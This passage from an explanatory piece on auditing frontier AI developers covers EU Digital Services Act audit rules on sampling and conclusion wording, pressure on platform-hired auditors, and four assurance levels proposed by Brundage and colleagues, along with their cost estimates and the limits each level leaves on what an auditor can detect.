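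EU law is more specific about samples, though for a different industry. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, requires samples to represent, among other things, the whole audit period and relevant changes to the service. The auditor must choose the sample size and sampling method without interference from the audited company and justify both in the report.

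The regulation sets no minimum sample size or confidence level and doesn't require a random sample. Under its recitals, though, auditors should minimise sampling risk, even if the recitals don't use that term. The recitals also suggest identifying the margin of error and justifying why it is acceptable. A sample of 21 launches picked for their warning signs would be hard to defend under this regulation. The mixed design fits it well, particularly because the regulation separately requires tests wherever the auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance.

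The regulation also limits how auditors can word their conclusions. For each obligation, the conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Comments are for improvements that don't affect whether the platform complied, so an auditor can't use them to soften a failure. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance must explain why. Auditors also have to state a materiality threshold, in words or numbers, before they start testing. This requirement would solve much of the problem with "substantially complied".

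Under these rules, the auditor would reach a separate conclusion on each of the invented developer's four controls. If staff published every safety report but missed a frontier sign-off that the auditor had defined as material, the opinion would be negative, because a good score on the reports couldn't make up for the missed sign-off.

Detailed rules haven't removed the pressure on auditors. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms hire their own auditors. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that the platform must publish the audit report, and that any opinion that isn't positive must include recommendations for achieving compliance. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave more critical opinions than other auditors did, some of them on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic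 risk enforcement?* (2025), X responded by hiring a different auditor, BDO, rather than working to carry out the recommendations. X may have had other reasons, but an auditor who saw this could easily conclude that blunt wording loses clients. Illinois also lets developers choose their auditors.

### Confidence and assurance

A 95% upper limit depends on the records being genuine and the list of launches being complete. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to express how far an auditor has checked such things.

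| Level | Typical work | What the auditor still can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| 2, moderate | Months of work on one or more systems and company practices, relying mainly on direct evidence | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
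| 3, high | Several years of access to all systems and decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous verification designed to catch deliberate deception | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. They roughly estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more.

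The wording of the conclusion should match the level of the audit. The sample conclusion for the first level is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability. For the second level, it is that the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment. This second conclusion is close to that of the frontier launch test described earlier, which also concerns a single launch.

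At the second assurance level, auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company isn't deceiving them. Random sampling removes the need for the first assumption for launches on the list, because the auditor can calculate how far the sample might differ from the rest, but the auditor still has to make the second. If the developer hid five launches or forged the minutes, the auditor could test 25 launches, find no deviations and report a false limit. The audit report should therefore state the assurance level next to the confidence level and name the records that the auditor accepted without verifying.

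The levels also help explain why a clean result for the frontier tier shouldn't be treated as a clean result for the whole company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for audits that examine a company's most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one, such as an internal tool with broader permissions. The finding about the audited system may be correct, but it is misleading to treat it as typical of the company's systems.

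They also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. For launch tests, this applies to any statement about next year's process but not to the count of this year's deviations. The auditor should name the changes that would call for a new test, such as new release software.

Brundage and colleagues consider a company's internal auditors too closely tied to it to provide credible assurance on their own. An internal auditor can use all the wording above in a report to the board, but if the company publishes that wording to reassure outsiders, it should say that its own staff did the testing.
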